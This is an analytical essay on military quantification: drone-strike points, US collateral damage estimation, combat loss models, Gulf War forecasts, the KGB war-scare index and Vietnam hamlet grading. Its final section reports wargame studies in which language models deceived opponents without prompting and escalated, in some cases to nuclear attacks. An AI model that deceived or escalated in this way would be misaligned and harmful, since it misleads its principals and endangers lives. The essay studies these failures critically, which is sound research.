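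There is better evidence that the points change what crews attack. Shevko (2025), in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, describes an early period when killing an infantryman earned three points (the BBC says two) and drone teams sometimes chased armoured vehicles while infantry advanced dangerously close to Ukrainian positions. The general staff raised the infantry value in response. In Business Insider's *Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026), Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said that newer rewards encouraged units to attack harder targets, including barracks and lorries more than 100 kilometres behind the front. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that the points were "absolutely" changing what soldiers attacked and that this was "the whole point of the system".

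If the values do affect which targets crews choose, so do mistakes in the values. Oleksandr Karpiuk, a drone pilot and officer, complained to Shevko that the tariff of mid-2025 gave crews no reason to look for Buk, Tor and S-300 air-defence systems, which shoot down Ukraine's most expensive aircraft and drones. A member of the 66th Brigade made a related complaint to DroneXL (2026): "If you only fight infantry, you're hitting what Russia doesn't value."

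Crews also earn points only for what they can prove. A member of a drone regiment told Shevko that his unit flew ten or fifteen kilometres behind Russian lines but earned nothing for missions it could not confirm. One soldier told the BBC that units wasted time trying to claim each other's hits, or struck vehicles that were already disabled. Shevko reports that some units withheld intelligence from their neighbours or moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones, leaving positions exposed. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands a drone regiment, defended the programme and blamed a minority of selfish commanders. Such commanders may be few, but the points give them a material reason to behave that way.

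### What the number leaves out

Some targets are useful alive. If an army is listening to an enemy officer's radio, killing him cuts off that information. American staffs are supposed to weigh this loss in an intelligence gain/loss assessment, and it can be large enough to change a plan. Suppose that target B in the missile example is such an officer, and that his conversations are worth 5 of his 6 points. Killing him then gains only 1 point, and both missiles should go to A even at its original value of 10. The program will value B correctly only if the people who know about the intercept are allowed to tell the people who set *V*, and intelligence agencies guard such secrets closely.

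Ukraine's points scheme awards ten times as much for capturing an enemy soldier as for killing one, because Ukraine can exchange the captive for one of its own prisoners. The Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* argues that a points scheme built within the law of armed conflict can encourage soldiers to comply with that law.

Political effects are harder to score. Killing a general may remove a capable commander, or it may remove the only person on the other side with the authority to agree to a ceasefire. Even the value of an ordinary infantryman depends on how one expects the war to end. *Ukraine uses business principles to maximize Russia's casualties and economic costs* (Ma, 2026) quotes Gian Gentile and Andrew Radin of the RAND think tank, who think that attrition could break Russia's will to fight. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment told The Washington Post that "just killing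 Russian infantry" would not win the war, and put more weight on strikes deeper behind the front. Twelve points for a soldier is a reasonable score if Gentile and Radin are right, but probably too high if Kofman is. *V* does not include harm to civilians, which the commander has to weigh separately.

The value of a target can also depend on which other targets are destroyed. If an enemy can supply his troops over either of two bridges, destroying one achieves little, but destroying both cuts him off. The standard formula adds up the value of each target separately, so it can't represent this. If a planner gives each bridge half the value of the pair, the resulting plan may destroy only one.

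A bridge that was worth ten missiles at dawn may be worth none once the enemy column has crossed it, and destroying it could hurt the defenders if they need it for their own counterattack. "Dynamic" versions of the assignment problem recalculate the plan as targets move and threat levels change. They can update positions from sensors, but if the commander's intentions change, the old value stays in the program until somebody corrects it.

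## How are civilian deaths estimated before a strike?

A proportionality judgment weighs a target's value against the civilian casualties expected from striking it. The fullest public account of how a military estimates those casualties is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B, 2015). A classified instruction has since replaced it, so current practice differs in places.

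### Five levels of analysis

In the earlier example of a warehouse that may hold rockets, with a block of flats across the road, staff first check the warehouse against the no-strike list of protected places. The list puts hospitals, schools, mosques, embassies, refugee camps and dams in its most sensitive category, and housing, markets and power stations in a less sensitive one. Places can lose this protection. If fighters store weapons in a school, for example, the command may take it off the list and attack it.

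A trained analyst then confirms that colleagues have positively identified the target, and searches images for civilian buildings nearby. The images should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if the commander agrees and nothing suggests the area has changed. The analyst draws a "collateral hazard area" around the target, using a radius that allows for both the warhead's effects and the chance that it lands off its aim point. If the area contains nothing civilian, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon usually produce a smaller area.

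| Level | What the analyst considers | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One radius large enough for almost any conventional US weapon | Almost any of those weapons |
| 2 | Guided weapons as a class | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuse | That warhead, used in that way |
| 4 | A warhead that explodes underground or inside the target, and how sturdy the neighbouring buildings are | That warhead with a delayed fuse |
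| 5 | The number of civilians likely to be killed or injured | An attack under stated conditions, such as time of day |

A low result still leaves some risk. At the first three levels, the radius is the distance beyond which a standing, unprotected person in a summer-weight uniform has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. At level 4, analysts assume that civilians are indoors, and the limit is instead less than 1% structural damage to their buildings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the effects of debris thrown by the blast have not been measured, although this debris has been a significant hazard in operations.

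Some targets, such as buildings with both civilian and military uses, need a casualty estimate regardless of the distances. If a food wholesaler shares the warehouse with the rocket crews, the method counts everyone inside as a civilian unless intelligence shows otherwise.

### An estimate for the block of flats

Suppose the flats are still inside the hazard area at level 4, so the analyst has to estimate casualties. (The numbers here are invented, and the real worksheet uses square feet.) The block has four floors of 600 m² each, and half of it lies within the hazard area, so the affected area is 1,200 m².

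A reference table gives the number of people per 1,000 m² for each type of building, with separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. It covers schools, hospitals, shops, offices and several classes of housing. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces the figures, and commands can replace them with local intelligence. In this case the table gives 5 people by day, when most residents are out, and 20 at night.

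The last input is the casualty factor, the share of those people whom the method expects the attack to kill or injure. It has only two possible values for a building like this. The factor is 0.25 if the flats lie entirely in the outer half of the weapon's radius, and 1 if any part of them lies in the inner half. The casualty estimate, which counts civilians, is then

(affected area ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor.

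| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| People per 1,000 m² | 5 | 20 |
| People in the affected area | 6 | 24 |
| Casualty factor | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Estimated civilian casualties | 1.5 | 6 |

The method rounds 1.5 up to 2. Suppose the non-combatant casualty cut-off value is 5, meaning that a strike predicted to cause more than 5 civilian casualties needs approval from a higher authority. The day estimate is below the cut-off and the night estimate is above it, so the analyst records the target as "low" with the restriction "Day attack only". A commander who wanted to attack at night would need approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated the decision. If the Secretary or the President raised the cut-off to 6, the night attack would also be "low", even though the same 24 people would be there in bed.

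Small differences in distance can also change the result. If the flats stood a few metres closer, with one corner in the inner half of the radius, the casualty factor would rise to 1. Even with the same affected area, the estimates would then be 6 by day and 24 by night, both above the cut-off. A smaller bomb might lower the estimates, so analysts work with the planners who choose the weapon.

The formula leaves out several ways the attack could kill people. It excludes unexpected passers-by and passing cars, because analysts can't predict where they will be. It assumes the weapon works as designed. It also omits secondary explosions, which happen when a strike sets off fuel or munitions at the target, even though the target here is a suspected rocket store. The instruction requires no estimate for tank guns, or for aircraft guns and rockets of up to 105 millimetres. The Joint Chiefs of Staff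 warn analysts never to present the result as a precise "casualty count".

### What the software does

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Defense Daily in January 2021 that neither the instruction nor its method was "an algorithm or computer program". It said trained analysts carry out the method using software that needs their direct input. The main program at the time was DCiDE, which a 2019 US Air Force document described as mandatory for estimating collateral damage from bombs and missiles. Later in 2021, Defense Daily reported that a newer tool, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, had absorbed DCiDE and automated more of the work.

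Software can search the no-strike database, display protected places on a map and calculate how far walls or other buildings would shield the flats. The hazard radii come from physics models, weapons tests and combat observations. Other programs predict how a chemical cloud would spread from a damaged factory. The analyst decides what each building is for, whether anyone could live in it, how much of it lies in the hazard area and whether to replace the standard population density with local intelligence. An analyst can also do the whole calculation with printed tables.

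Central Command is right about who does the casualty calculation, but the calculation is still an algorithm, a fixed sequence of steps that a computer or a person can carry out. Two analysts who enter the same numbers will get the same estimate, so its quality depends on those numbers, which can be poor. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that planners used old census figures, which built a bias into the models. He later helped a university develop tools for the Pentagon that use mobile phone data to show when people are in an area.

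### What if the warehouse is a school?

Analysts estimate civilian deaths after the target has been identified. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation, reports that the officer who approves a strike needs "reasonable certainty" that the target serves the enemy. This standard leaves room for doubt, but the worksheet for the estimate has no place to record it. The analyst checks that the identification is complete and then treats it as correct.

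Suppose there is a 10% chance that the warehouse is really a school, and that a daytime strike on the school would kill 150 people in all. The expected toll by day is then

0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 150 = 16.35,

or about 16 people instead of 1.5. No single strike would produce that result. Most likely it would kill or injure one or two people in the flats, but one time in ten it would kill 150.

The doubt also reverses the choice between day and night. The expected toll at night would stay at 6, because the classrooms would be empty. Under a "day attack only" restriction, meant to protect the people in the flats, the bomb would fall while the children were in class. Even if the chance of a mistake were much smaller, the day attack would have the higher expected toll as long as that chance was above about 3%. The example is realistic, since a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

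The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. Better identification could therefore save more lives than a more refined casualty formula. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* suggests that AI could make target vetting faster and more accurate. Even if it did, the officer approving a strike would still need to know how uncertain the identification was and consider that alongside the casualty estimate.

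### The cut-off value and its removal

The American cut-off grew out of a missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, the crew of an armed Predator drone found him in Kandahar. Peter Gersten, who headed the Predator operations cell, told Defense Daily that a Central Command lawyer stopped the strike because four unidentified people were near Omar. Gersten was sure that they were bodyguards. Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance, so that a commander whose limit was six could strike without an argument if four bystanders were present. Commanders first wanted the number partly to get strikes approved, though it later became known as a restriction.

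The limit for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30 expected civilian deaths. For much of Barack Obama's presidency it was zero for most targets, until the rules were relaxed at the end of 2016. The limit also depended on the target's value. Gersten recalled a cut-off of 30 for Osama bin Laden and zero for a low-level commander. In May 2013, Obama announced a related policy that required "near certainty" that drone strikes outside declared war zones would cause no civilian casualties. *Double Standards* (2021) studies that policy's effects in Pakistan.

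The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. Its spokesman Mike Howard said of such cut-offs in 2021 that "we did not find them to be either effective or useful".

Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thought removing the cut-off was a mistake, because a cut-off forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties they would accept before they enter a new theatre of war. Chris Woods, who directed a British group that monitors civilian harm, said that lower cut-offs led to better outcomes for civilians. His claim is plausible but hard to establish from the American record, because the United States relaxed its rules during the battle for Mosul, and fighting in a crowded city would have raised casualties under any rules.

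David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a cut-off of zero expected civilian deaths was much stricter than the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. He gave no figures for the lives lost through delay, which would vary by target. Gersten objected that a number fixed in advance can't allow for the confusion and speed of combat. Garlasco thought the cut-off was little use if nobody could trust the estimates compared with it. He preferred a wider set of measures, including casualty tracking, investigations and changes to training.

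It is also unclear how much the cut-off restrained anyone. Khan reports that officials said the military discarded targets above it. But Gersten recalled that in the campaign against Islamic State, he would wake General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a cut-off of 15, and "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best. On his account, the cut-off affected who had to be called but not whether the strike went ahead. Holewinski could reply that the cut-off was meant to prompt that call, but the call only helps if the person who answers asks questions.

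A cut-off applies to each strike separately, so none of two hundred daytime attacks like the one on the warehouse would need higher approval, even though their expected total would be 300 civilian casualties.

A strict limit on expected civilian deaths can also influence how planners reach an estimate. In June 2015, American planners prepared an attack on an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The Dutch air force was to drop the bombs, and it accepted only strikes expected to kill no civilians. Khan describes planners reworking the attack until their model predicted no civilian deaths. The method is meant to help planners choose weapons that protect civilians, but its formula excludes secondary explosions, and no choice of bomb could remove the explosives already in the factory. The factory blew up with a visible shock wave that extended more than 225 metres, and as many as 70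 people died. Many were from displaced families who had moved into abandoned houses nearby. Airwars, which records civilian harm from air strikes, finds secondary explosions listed throughout the military's assessments as a likely cause of death and injury.

### Did the predictions come true?

A fair test of a casualty estimate requires many strikes, because a single strike can't confirm or refute it. For an estimate of two casualties, one could check whether, say, 100 strikes with that estimate killed or injured about 200 people in total. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for American strikes. A 2018 study co-written by Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, found that the military had never calibrated its formal estimation process against real outcomes. Lewis told Defense Daily that strikes on buildings repeatedly caused civilian casualties that nobody had anticipated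 when approving the strikes.

The Pentagon replied that it regularly updates the method using analysis of weapons and strikes. Howard told Defense Daily that statistics on a single tool were generally impractical, since civilian casualties also depend on the enemy's conduct and the circumstances of each operation. It would indeed be hard to isolate the effect of one program, but Lewis's test only requires recording the predicted and actual casualties for each strike. The test could even benefit the military, because if the method overestimates casualties in some situations, correcting it would allow more strikes.

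Without such a test, the best public evidence is Khan's review of 1,311 Pentagon assessments. The assessments examine reports that air strikes harmed civilians in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military judged 216 of the reports credible. Khan's investigation also included visits to the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. The table shows how often four causes appeared; a single strike can involve several.

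| Cause | In the Pentagon's records | At the sites visited |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians mistaken for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of cases, nearly a third of casualties |
| Civilians not detected | A fifth of cases | 37% of cases, nearly three-quarters of casualties |
| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of casualties |
| People entering the area after the weapon's release | More than half of cases, 10% of casualties | No figure |

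Only the failure to detect civilians is an error in the numbers that analysts enter. The formula leaves out secondary explosions and unexpected passers-by, and it assumes that the target has been correctly identified. Even a perfect density table would therefore have prevented only some of these deaths.

The 4% figure for mistaken identity is hard to reconcile with the footnote that attributes most incidents to it. Lewis and a colleague offered an explanation in their own dissenting footnote to a 2018 Joint Chiefs study. They expected the military to undercount such mistakes because it had few troops on the ground to check who had died. The higher figure from the site visits supports their explanation.

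War also changes where people sleep. In July 2016, US special forces bombed what they took for Islamic State staging areas at Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria. About 200 villagers had been spending their nights in four houses far from the front line because they thought it safer. A table based on normal village life wouldn't suggest 50 people per house. The strike killed more than 120 of the villagers, according to Khan, while the military's investigation put civilian deaths at between 7 and 24.

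Khan's records can't be used to calculate an error rate for the method, because these cases all come from strikes that somebody complained about. A strike that harms no civilians produces no allegation, so successful predictions go unnoticed. American forces carried out more than 50,000 air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan over about five years, and the method may have worked well in most of them.

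Failed predictions can also go unnoticed, so the military needs better counts of the dead before it can test its predictions. In January 2017, US forces struck a house in the Zerai district of Mosul after predicting no civilian casualties. The military reviewed 82 seconds of video taken after the strike, saw no dead civilians and dismissed the reports of deaths. Any comparison made then would have shown the estimate to be exactly right. In September 2020, the Pentagon acknowledged that the strike had killed 16 civilians. Among all 1,311 assessments, investigators visited the site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two.

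Another defence is that many of these strikes never had a full estimate. But the Zerai and Hawija strikes were both planned in advance, and at the sites Khan visited, mistaken identity was as common in planned strikes as in hurried ones. McNeal wrote in *Guest Post* that all air-to-ground operations in Afghanistan had been pre-planned since at least June 2009, except in emergencies. But most strikes against Islamic State were "dynamic", meaning that crews identified and attacked the target within minutes or hours. In those strikes, staff might replace the formal calculation with a quick look at a video feed, sometimes for as little as 11 seconds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call estimates made in the field a "degraded mode" that increases risk.

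In the deadliest acknowledged case, a US aircraft bombed a building in Mosul's al-Jadidah district on 17 March 2017 to kill two snipers who were firing on Iraqi troops. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Defense Daily reports that planners skipped even an informal estimate just before the strike because the threat was immediate and earlier observation suggested that civilians were unlikely to be there. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The investigating officer concluded that the general who approved the strike would have refused if he had known how many people were inside. John Emery, a scholar who has written about these estimates, called the deaths foreseeable.

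Such errors also affect the legal assessment. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* explains that proportionality legally depends on what the attacker knew or should have known before the strike. A mistaken estimate of zero civilian deaths can therefore make a very deadly strike appear proportionate, unless the mistake was unreasonable.

Total death counts show that official figures are too low, but they don't show whether the estimates made before strikes were accurate. By late 2021 the US military had acknowledged 1,417 civilian deaths from air strikes in the campaign in Iraq and Syria. The Cipher Brief had earlier reported an outside count of at least 7,200. CNA, an American research organisation, also finds that data on Pakistan and Afghanistan point to higher casualties than official statements suggested. Neither comparison includes the predictions made before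 each strike. A campaign could kill thousands of civilians even if every estimate were accurate, if commanders approved enough strikes that they expected to kill civilians.

### What the Pentagon has kept secret

Outsiders can't use the released instruction to recalculate the estimate for a real strike because its density table is blank and the tables of weapon radii are on a classified network. The current version of the instruction, 3160.01C, is also classified.

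The Pentagon had released no data on whether DCiDE reduced civilian casualties when Defense Daily asked about the program in 2021. Khan had received fewer than half of at least 2,866 casualty assessments for Iraq and Syria, and some of those she received were heavily redacted. Lewis had tried to analyse the assessments together for the 2018 Joint Chiefs study, but almost all of his findings were missing from the final report. The Pentagon has never published another high-level study of the air campaign, though its inspector general released a redacted evaluation in 2021 that judged the targeting process sound.

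## Can a model forecast an enemy's intentions or the losses of a war?

Before a war, a government needs casualty estimates for the whole campaign, above all for its own soldiers. It also wants to know whether the enemy means to attack. Mathematical models of losses go back to the First World War, when Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, and M. Osipov, a Russian, independently wrote equations for how two armies wear each other down. In 2017, many US Army combat simulations were still based on modified versions of Lanchester's equations.

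### Lanchester's square law

Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 800, and every soldier can shoot at anyone on the other side. Each side then loses people at a rate that depends on how many enemies are still shooting. Call the two numbers *A* and *B*, and let *a* and *b* be the number of enemies that one soldier on each side puts out of action per minute. Then

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle. If all the soldiers are equally effective, *a* and *b* can both be set to 1, and the constant is 1,000² − 800² = 360,000. When the last of the 800 falls, *A*² must still be 360,000, so 600 of the larger side remain.

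A larger force fires more shots and loses a smaller share of its soldiers to each enemy shot. Its strength therefore rises with the square of its size, but only in direct proportion to its soldiers' effectiveness. An army with half as many soldiers needs each of them to be four times as effective to fight to a draw. The table shows what happens to the forces of 1,000 and 800 as the smaller side's soldiers become more effective.

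| Effectiveness of the smaller side's soldiers | Winner | Winner's survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (equal) | Larger side | 600 |
| 1.25 | Larger side | 447 |
| 1.5 | Larger side | 200 |
| 1.6 | Smaller side | 122 |

Raising the estimate from 1.5 to 1.6 changes a planner's forecast from a costly victory to the loss of the whole force. Nobody can measure the figure that precisely before a war, because it depends on training, morale, terrain and surprise.

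The estimate also depends on the choice of equation. If soldiers fight one against one, as with swords, Lanchester's linear law applies, and the number of soldiers on each side is not squared. The equal fight then leaves the larger side with 200 survivors instead of 600. In both versions the losers fight to the last soldier, which real armies seldom do.

### Forecasts of the Gulf War

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American officials and scholars tried to predict the losses in a war to drive it out. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) compares the main attempts. The institute succeeded the company of Trevor Dupuy, one of the forecasters. The table's figures cover US forces only.

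| Forecaster | Killed and wounded | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Security Council (press report, September 1990) | 20,000–30,000 | No figure |
| Barry Posen, political scientist (November) | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 in the low case |
| Joshua Epstein, military analyst (December) | 3,000–16,000 | 1,049–4,136 |
| Central Command medical staff (December) | 20,000 | 7,000 |
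| Trevor Dupuy, for his preferred plan | 5,759 | 1,154 |
| John Mearsheimer, political scientist (January 1991) | No figure | Under 1,000 |
| Army personnel command (February) | 20,000 in five days | No figure |
| **Actual result** | **About 615** | **148** |

Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, calculated that even the best published forecast was about three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. Mearsheimer came closest, without a computer model, by comparing the quality of the two armies. But he predicted only that deaths would be under 1,000, and the actual number was less than a sixth of that. He also did not foresee the 38 days of bombing before the ground attack. One success in one war is weak evidence that judgement forecasts better than calculation, especially as most of the other experts who gave a view had also expected heavy losses.

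In *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, Anderson (2020) traces part of the Army's error to its planning tables. An officer looked up the daily loss rate for the type of operation and multiplied it by his unit's strength. For a division attacking a fortified zone, the rate for battle losses was 6.3% on the first day and 3.2% on each later day. If replacements kept the division at 15,000 soldiers, it would lose 945 on the first day and 2,865 over the first five days. Seven such divisions would lose about 20,000 in those five days, the same as the personnel command's forecast, though that may be a coincidence.

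The rates came mainly from the First World War and the Korean War, and the table had no entry for the enemy, so an officer would have got the same estimate for an attack on elite troops as for one on hungry conscripts. In early 1990, two RAND analysts had already told Pentagon officials that the department's approach to developing and using combat models was "fatally flawed" (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991).

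Dupuy, a retired colonel, used a model that compared the strength of two opposing forces after adjusting for training, morale, leadership and other human factors, using data from past battles. In a post-mortem, his company, HERO-TNDA (1991), explained that he had rated US forces as twice as effective as Iraqi ones and multiplied that ratio by about three to account for air power.

Sources differ on exactly what he predicted. Anderson says he forecast 3,337 casualties in a January 1991 book and fewer than 2,000 in testimony to Congress, while the company's own post-mortem gives 5,759. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016) lists estimates for five plans, from 380 casualties for ten days of bombing to 16,645 at the top of the range for a frontal assault. The actual total was below the range for every plan that included a ground attack.

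Dupuy also had the wrong troop numbers. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016), he assumed that 480,000 Iraqis would face 435,000 coalition ground troops. The coalition had about 540,000, and desertion and bombing had left only 200,000 to 220,000 Iraqis. Under Lanchester's square law, that correction alone would increase the coalition's relative fighting strength about eightfold.

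After the war, Dupuy changed his factors for air power, surprise and Iraqi combat effectiveness and got 496 American casualties, within a fifth of his own count for the ground fighting. Anderson gets even closer by limiting Dupuy's forecast to a five-day war. Both figures depend on facts that nobody had beforehand, so neither is a forecast. They mostly show how much the model's estimate changes when someone adjusts the inputs.

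### Did the Iraqis simply refuse to fight?

Epstein, who had used a combat model to make his forecast, defended the forecast to the Los Angeles Times in *Doomsday for War Forecasts* (1991). He argued that the Iraqis hadn't resisted, and said, "If the war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply." Government Executive's *Pentagon war game simulations grow more complex* (2001) likewise notes that computers could calculate whether a stealth aircraft would evade Iraqi radar, but not whether Iraqi troops would surrender. This explains the forecast's error but doesn't excuse it, because a president deciding on a war needs to know whether the other side will fight.

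Biddle estimates that the crews of at least 600 tanks in the better Iraqi divisions did fight, which is more tanks than the entire German army had in Normandy in July 1944. In the battle of 73 Easting, three American cavalry troops, each with 20 to 30 armoured vehicles, met a brigade of the Republican Guard. The Iraqis returned fire and counterattacked. They lost 113 armoured vehicles, while Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle and killed one soldier.

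Biddle argues that skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. Iraqi mistakes gave American weapons the kind of targets they had on a test range. He thinks coalition losses would probably have reached or exceeded the pre-war forecasts if Iraq had made fewer mistakes, even with the same technology, and that the mistakes alone would not have kept losses so low if the coalition had used older weapons. If he is right, a forecaster could have counted every tank correctly and still been wrong by a factor of ten. However, his evidence comes partly from computer simulations of the battle that changed one factor at a time, so it has some of the same problems as the models he criticises.

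Forecasts can also lead planners to change the plan being assessed. The earliest official estimates probably assumed a frontal attack by a single Army corps alongside the Marines. The Bush administration approved a flanking attack with two corps instead, partly because of the expected casualties. Judging the September forecast by the losses from a different operation would be unfair, but the personnel command still expected 20,000 casualties in February, when the new plan was in place.

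Anderson reports that the overestimates led the Army Reserve to prepare 10,000 hospital beds and call up some or all of the staff of 24 hospitals. He also worries that talk of mass casualties could have eroded public support. Still, a general would rather have thousands of empty beds than too few. The larger danger is that a government gives up a justified war, or accepts a bad settlement, because an estimate is thirty times too high.

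### The KGB's index of Soviet strength

A forecast of losses assumes that a war will happen. In 1981 Soviet intelligence began a worldwide effort to find out whether one was coming, by collecting signs that the United States and its allies were preparing to strike first. The effort was called Operation RYAN, after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

The KGB had also been running a computer model for this purpose since 1979. The main public account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The government declassified much of it in 2015. According to the board, the model held 40,000 weighted items of data, and about 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. The Soviet planning agency supplied secret figures on the state budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The designers reportedly based the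 items on the military, political and economic factors that they thought had decided the Second World War.

The program set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. Its experts considered the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike at 60, though they would have preferred 70, and treated 40 as the critical threshold. Some KGB officers at first expected technical progress to raise the score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. Because the United States always counts as 100, the score can fall even if Soviet power doesn't. For example, if American power grew by a third and Soviet power stayed the same, a Soviet score of 60 would become 45.

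The model estimated how close the United States was to decisive superiority, not what American leaders intended. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it had that superiority. This is doubtful, since the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union throughout the 1950s and did not attack. The choice of inputs is also odd, because a large workforce helps a country outproduce its enemy over four years but does little for it in a nuclear exchange that might last an hour.

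### How much did the index influence Soviet leaders?

The KGB reportedly sent results to the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, once a month. The board thought a computer model would have appealed to the Politburo's members, nearly all of whom had trained as engineers. A partly redacted passage mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the model's figure falling below 40. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model or that anyone had tied it to military plans, and concluded that the model's influence on the leadership was unclear.

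The board was more confident that the fear behind the model was real. Soviet submarines shortened their launch times. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert in November 1983, during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Fischer (1997), a CIA historian, also judged the fear probably genuine.

In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles disputes much of this. Using archives from former Soviet allies, he found that RYAN was "little more than a fledgling research and development project" in 1983. He argues that the story that RYAN nearly led to war over Able Archer comes from one man, the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky, who retold it several times. Miles also quotes Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, telling his East German counterpart in July 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war". By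 the board's account, Andropov had warned a KGB conference two months earlier that an American first strike was possible.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The KGB could have had a working program that produced a monthly score while its worldwide network of warning signs was still unfinished, and leaders can worry about an attack without believing that one is under way. Miles has the stronger case on the narrower question of whether Able Archer almost caused a nuclear war. The available files can't settle everything because the KGB's own archives remain closed. According to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, most of the newly available East German and KGB papers on RYAN date from 1984 onwards and don't cover the exercise.

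American analysts also had to judge Soviet intentions, and in 1984 they concluded with great confidence that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board thought they should have set out several explanations and rated each on how likely it was and how much harm wrongly rejecting it would do. An analyst could then consider Soviet fear unlikely and still advise caution about the next exercise. The board's advice is sound even if Miles is right about 1983.

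### Grading the hamlets of Vietnam

RYAN depended on officers who had orders to look for signs of an attack. People who know what their superiors want to measure may change what they report, as happened in the American war in Vietnam.

From 1967, US advisers in each district of South Vietnam used the Hamlet Evaluation System to grade thousands of hamlets every month. They gave each hamlet a letter from A to E on 18 factors covering security and development. A computer used the grades to calculate the share of the population living in "relatively secure" places (graded C or better). Officials cited this share as evidence of progress. It was about 67% at the end of 1967, and fell to about 60% after communist forces attacked towns and cities across the country a few weeks later in the Tet offensive.

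Small changes in the grades could change how many people counted as secure. Suppose that an A is worth 5 points and an E is worth 1, and the computer rounds the average. A hamlet with 43 points over 18 factors averages 2.39, which is a D. If the adviser raises two of the factors by one grade each, the average becomes 2.5, the hamlet becomes a C, and all its inhabitants count as secure. The adviser might raise the grades without lying, since he often couldn't visit a hamlet at night, when the guerrillas were most active, and his commanders wanted to see improvement.

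In 1970 the Americans introduced a version in which advisers answered fixed questions about events and conditions, and a central program applied weights the advisers didn't know. This made it harder to aim for a particular grade, but it didn't help advisers who didn't know who controlled the hamlet after dark.

### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models, which are trained on vast collections of text, can process intelligence reports and generate arguments from an enemy's point of view and a proposed course of action within minutes. Their assumptions come from the training text and the instructions rather than from coefficients that someone enters, so an officer can't look up a coefficient of 1.5 and see what happens at 1.6.

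*How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) describes two simulations of such models in crises. In a 2026 simulation, Kenneth Payne placed GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in a nuclear crisis. The models practised deception without prompting and reasoned about what their opponents believed. None ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even under acute pressure, and the simulations included strategic nuclear attacks. In a 2024 study, J. P. Rivera and colleagues tested five models in a wargame at Stanford University. All five escalated, in some cases to the use of nuclear weapons, and operators could not reliably predict when.

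Payne's most surprising finding is that the three language models in his simulations escalated faster when both sides had high credibility. According to deterrence theory, a believable threat prevents war because the other side expects it to be carried out. If real governments behaved like the models, making threats more believable would be dangerous. But a staff officer can't assume that the government in Moscow or Beijing would behave as the models did.

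The absence of withdrawals is hard to interpret for a similar reason. It could be a lasting trait of the models or a result of the scenario, the permitted moves or the way the game ends. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by changing the rules and by having human experts play the same crisis with the same choices. If the experts also never withdrew, the game would be the more likely cause.

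Even experts in a wargame only imperfectly represent leaders. They aren't risking their families or an election, and they usually can't delay a decision for a week while diplomats talk to the other side. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev both made concessions, some of them in secret. A simulation that leaves out secret talks can't show whether its players would have used them. Running a simulation a thousand times shows more precisely how one model plays one scenario, but it adds no evidence from real crises.

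Küsters and Conradie accept that behaviour in simulations may not carry over to real operations. Two simulations with eight models are enough to support their narrower conclusion that models trained for general purposes do not automatically learn restraint. Newer models may behave differently, so each one needs its own test.

They also worry about officers who work alongside a model, because it gives wrong answers in the same fluent, confident prose as right ones. The Army's 1990 loss table was at least visibly crude, and its footnotes showed which wars its figures came from. A language model's three-page assessment of an enemy leader may have no better basis, but it reads like the work of someone who has studied him for years.

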